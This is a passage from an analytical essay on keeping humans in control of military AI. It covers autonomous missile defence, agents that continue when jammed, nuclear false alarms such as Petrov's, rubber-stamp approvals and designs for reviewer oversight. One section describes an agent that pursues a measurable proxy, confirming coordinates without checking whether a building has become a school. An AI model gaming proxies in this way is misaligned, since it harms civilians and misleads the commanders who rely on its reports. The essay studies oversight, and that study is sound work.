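Michael's other example is a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond. According to an Associated Press story in The Republic, he considers an automatic response low-risk because the interception happens in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you."

He is probably right about space, but Patriot's automatic mode also began there and became dangerous among friendly aircraft. The argument from speed therefore depends on what else is in the sky as well as how many seconds remain.

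Michael also rejected granting exceptions one at a time. SecurityWeek quotes him as saying that he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years, so the Pentagon demanded "all lawful use". Anthropic answered that today's leading systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons." A list of exceptions does go out of date, but the example of a missile in space cannot justify uses that nobody has thought of yet. Each of those would need its own evidence.

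### When the radio link fails

A robot that needs approval for every step cannot continue once an enemy jams its radio link. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) proposes treating AI agents as subordinates. The commander would state an intent beforehand, give each agent only tasks it has qualified for, and let it continue when the commander is unreachable, while remaining accountable for every risk.

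Nichols practises this at home with dozens of agents that hunt for underpriced computer hardware, where a mistake costs him little. He acknowledges that agents perform unevenly. In one set of tests, a leading model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. That is a good reason to qualify agents by task, but it also means a commander can't assume that an agent that succeeds at hard tasks will manage easy ones.

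The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation replies in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that an enemy can use electronic warfare and false data to turn reliance on autonomy into "a targetable vulnerability". An enemy who can jam the operator's signal may also be able to jam or fake satellite navigation, so the robot could lose contact with its operator and track of its position at the same time. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, so autonomy isn't the only remedy for jamming.

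A machine's load should determine what it does after losing contact. A robot carrying water can continue along its mapped route, because at worst the army loses the robot and the water. An armed drone should break off its mission unless its commander has already judged that any attack within a set area and time would be lawful.

### Exceptions and the duty to check

Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that an agent may pursue a measurable stand-in for the real goal and ignore rare cases. For example, an agent scored on how many coordinates it confirms isn't rewarded for checking whether a building is now a school. A person can draw on knowledge missing from the file, as one officer did before the Belgrade bombing when he remembered where the supply office was.

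But people also miss rare events, and their interventions can do harm, as when an F/A-18 pilot touches the stick during a catapult launch. A person helps with exceptions only if they know something the machine doesn't and have time to use it, and the pilot has neither advantage during the launch. Kahn notes that armed forces have never made human control a standard condition for giving work to machines.

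Supporters of human control also appeal to the law. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes a December 2025 draft from the UN talks, which said that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is needed to comply with the law of war, including the duty to take precautions in attack. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that American and international law require human responsibility "whether you're talking about a bow and arrow" or an autonomous weapon.

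Commanders' duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians is a strong argument for having somebody who must answer for an attack, but a weaker one for having a person approve each action. A commander can meet much of that duty beforehand by checking the area, the weapon and the intelligence. If software becomes better than people at noticing civilians, the duty could even require commanders to use it.

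### Time to hesitate

A soldier may spare someone out of compassion, confusion or a whim. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI published an argument that autonomous weapons leave "no room for hesitation or change of heart". Tech Policy Press's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Right for Machine Hesitation* calls hesitation "a uniquely human capacity".

Nishtha Gupta, a master's student writing in Policy Options, wants Canada to guarantee reviewers enough time and information to stop an attack. She cites reports that Israeli officers spent 20 seconds approving each target proposed by a system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. At that pace, an officer in the loop would have almost no time to reconsider a target and could approve 180 an hour, about 18 of them mistaken.

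Heller's point applies here too, because a soldier with time to think may also act on fear or revenge. On a ship under missile attack, hesitation can kill the crew. The argument for allowing time to think is much stronger for fixed targets, where waiting usually does little harm. A headquarters could require a day's delay before striking any building, but this would only postpone the same decision unless the day were used for a task such as looking for new evidence.

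### Control of escalation

If two armies let software respond to each other's moves, each response can trigger the next before any person understands what is happening. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that AI systems built for speed can fall into such "action-reaction cycles", and that human commanders are valuable partly because they can slow things down.

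People can also fall into these cycles, especially when they follow procedures written for speed. After false missile warnings put American bombers on alert in 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the alert and start their own, causing a "chain reaction". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), an unnamed official would not rule this out and said he hoped the Soviets had the same safeguards. Both superpowers had people in the loop, so their false alarms are a useful test of how much those people contributed.

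### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the Soviet centre that ran early-warning satellites when a computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think that the satellite, the sun and an American missile base had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The reflection resembled the glow of rocket exhaust.

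Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. But the satellite's picture showed no launch, and Petrov doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and unreliable. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Few people question Petrov's judgement, but historians dispute how much depended on it. The Arms Control Association repeats his account that he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the computer sent the alert to the General Staff before Petrov made his report. Several command posts above him would also have assessed the alarm.

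Podvig adds that Soviet plans called for launching only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. In 1983, leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch any missiles. Podvig therefore considers the danger somewhat exaggerated, although the 2000 article he co-wrote had called the incident "all but disastrous".

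Chatham House, a London think tank, gives Petrov more credit than Podvig does because his report calmed a situation that could have led to the preliminary command. The two accounts are compatible, since Petrov could have removed a real danger while war was still several steps away. Podvig's account of Soviet procedure makes it hard to believe that Petrov alone prevented a war, but it relies heavily on memoirs and interviews because almost no documents are available.

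### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the display matched an all-out attack and appeared at more than one command post, so it didn't look like a local fault. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

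Accounts differ on how people reacted. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015) reports that the alert ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm an attack. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. If the later account is right, trained staff believed what their screens showed for longer than the usual account suggests.

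The alarm of 3 June 1980 is a clearer case of people trusting a faulty display. Podvig (2023) reconstructs it almost minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*. At 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two incoming missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. A faulty chip costing less than 50 cents had put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles.

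Duty officers could also see data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. Even so, the command sent bomber crews to start their engines at 2.27. NORAD gave the all-clear at 2.28, but the Pentagon's command centre called a conference at 2.39 and raised it to a more serious level at 2.49. Two minutes later an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alert ended after 33 minutes. On 6 June the fault returned, and the crews started their engines again, although officers already knew the system was producing false messages.

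Podvig concludes that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything." Harold Brown, the defence secretary, drew the opposite lesson and assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken." Scott Sagan of Stanford University thought Brown too optimistic, because officers might have gone further if the alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test.

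The record supports Brown on one point, since people did stop each alert. But they could check independent sensors, and the procedures began with reversible steps. An officer with only the faulty display and a single button to launch everything would have been a much weaker safeguard.

### Why remembered successes prove so little

Chatham House (2022) cites an earlier study that found human judgement had frequently averted nuclear incidents. These incidents can't show how often human doubt is right, because no Soviet missile attack ever came, and an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking would have been right every time. Doubt can also be disastrous. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft, and a lieutenant who was expecting American bombers told them not to worry.

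The forum post *We live in the luckiest timeline* argues that nobody would be left to write about the worst failures, and concludes that survivors can learn almost nothing about how likely such disasters are. This goes too far, because records of near misses can show which checks worked and why. But these records cannot give a success rate, which would require a list of every alarm, true or false, and how the officer judged each one.

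Partial American records show that officials held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year in 1979 and 1980 about signals from the warning system, and assessed fewer than 100 a year as potential threats to North America. Podvig reports a rare case with a count of individual responses. In the mid-1970s a fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 Soviet missile command centres, and only one obeyed. This is impressive, but the centres may all have noticed the same clue, so this single event does not amount to 30 separate tests of human judgement.

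### When approval is only a click

A third view is that a person who approves everything is worse than no person, because the approval reassures everyone else. Kahn says that a human in the loop can create "a false sense of security". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* describes a hypothetical officer who authorises a strike. The system logs her approval, though she was "in the loop in name only".

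Whether a reviewer who approves items without reading them is worse than no reviewer depends on how other people respond to the approval. Suppose software gets 20 of every 1,000 items wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, so that ten get through. If commanders feel safe enough to double the number of items, 20 errors get through, as many as with no reviewer at the original pace. A reviewer who never reads anything catches no errors, so any extra risk that commanders take because of the approval makes the result worse than having no reviewer. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this effect. The Patriot tactical director's order in 2003 shows that it can occur, because the director expected someone else to make the final decision.

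Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that AI agents built on language models will make even a conscientious reviewer ineffective. In one of her examples, a commander thinks there is a hostage in one of several trucks and asks an agent to find out which. The agent divides the request into smaller goals, sends sensors to collect more data and decides how to interpret conflicting reports. It may also use its memory of earlier missions to decide how much evidence is enough. The commander then sees a recommended truck and some reasons.

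Davidovic argues that human judgement must be part of the explanation for why a force struck one target rather than another. She compares a commander who gives final approval to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left the man's alibi out of the file. The prosecutor signed the charge, but the officer's choice of what to include explains why the man was charged. Davidovic calls final approval in such cases "window-dressing".

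She thinks testing an agent before use is not enough, because an agent that revises its plans moves too far from what its developers intended. People could supervise it as it works, but they would need another AI system to follow so much processing in real time, and that system would also have to interpret what it sees.

The argument is persuasive where the reviewer has no access to what the agent discarded. It is less so for a fixed building, where a reviewer can open a recent satellite image and start again. Human analysts also leave things out, as the Minab records show, although in that case a person's judgement still explains the result. It is uncertain how soon the problem will arise. Davidovic acknowledges that there is no public evidence that a language-model agent is central to Lattice, the battle-management program she uses as her model. She considers a ban unrealistic and proposes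 better testing, along with fixed limits that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. In her plain-language summary, she adds that treating approval as a checkbox gives only the appearance of safety and accountability.

### Five ways to place a person

The Institute for National Strategic Studies recommends that a person approve decisions that commit a force, supervise faster work, and shape the system's thresholds and aims beforehand. Annett and Giordano similarly match the kind of human involvement to a system's level of autonomy. Neither proposal includes trial results, so the evidence in the table comes from the earlier cases and experiments.

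| Where the person acts | Failure this could have caught | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The unplanned launch at the F/A-18, if firing had needed its own command | Time, especially when many missiles arrive together | Mixed: F-35 mechanics caught false groundings by inspecting the jet; West Point cadets probably missed about three in ten AI mistakes |
| Sets limits beforehand | The Tornado shoot-down, if the criteria had covered only Iraq's weapons | Real threats outside the limits get through | Good for a narrow task: Auto GCAS acts only at the last moment and has saved at least 12 F-16s |
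| Handles flagged exceptions | The Minab strike, if a warning about old intelligence had blocked it | False flags, and errors that nobody wrote a test for | Mixed: correct alerts cut prescribing errors, but people missed errors without an alert |
| Audits random samples | Widespread old labels in the target database | Staff hours; most individual errors stay hidden | Sound statistics, but no published military trial |
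| Plants known errors | Reviewers who confirm coordinates but not a building's use | Staff hours, and the risk that test data enter live use | Laboratory practice with frequent targets reduced misses |

Having a person approve each action is worthwhile when that person has separate evidence and enough time. Limits set in advance work even when there is no time for review, but whoever writes them has to foresee the danger. For example, a limit on how old intelligence can be would have been easy to write before the Iran campaign.

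Commanders could bypass the prompts that warned them about old intelligence, but such flags need to have consequences. A stricter system would hold the strike until a named person recorded why the target was still valid. Too many false flags would make this too burdensome, so a headquarters would have to measure how often they occur.

Commanders would learn from an audit how bad their records were, which they cannot learn from a general warning. If a share *p* of entries is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* entries contains at least one error is about 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 2 per cent of 10,000 entries are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95 per cent chance of including an error. At 20 minutes an entry, checking that sample takes 50 hours. If only one entry in a thousand is wrong, a 95 per cent chance requires a sample of about 3,000, which takes 1,000 hours to check. A sample of 150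 also has only a 1.5 per cent chance of including any particular school. The audit is useful for persuading commanders to recheck the whole list before they use it.

A target-checking unit could test its reviewers by planting errors in the records they check. Airport security already does this with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The unit could add a few entries for buildings that have visibly become clinics or shops and count how many its reviewers catch. The results would show which reviewers only confirm coordinates, and feedback might improve their attention. Reviewers may still be worse at catching the targeting software's own errors than the planted ones.

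False targets planted to test reviewers can be mistaken for real ones, as test data and training attacks have been in nuclear warning systems. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed an attack because test data had entered a live system. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander ran a training attack for a visiting party official without telling his superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff. A planted target therefore needs a hidden mark that makes the strike-planning software refuse it even if the reviewer approves it.
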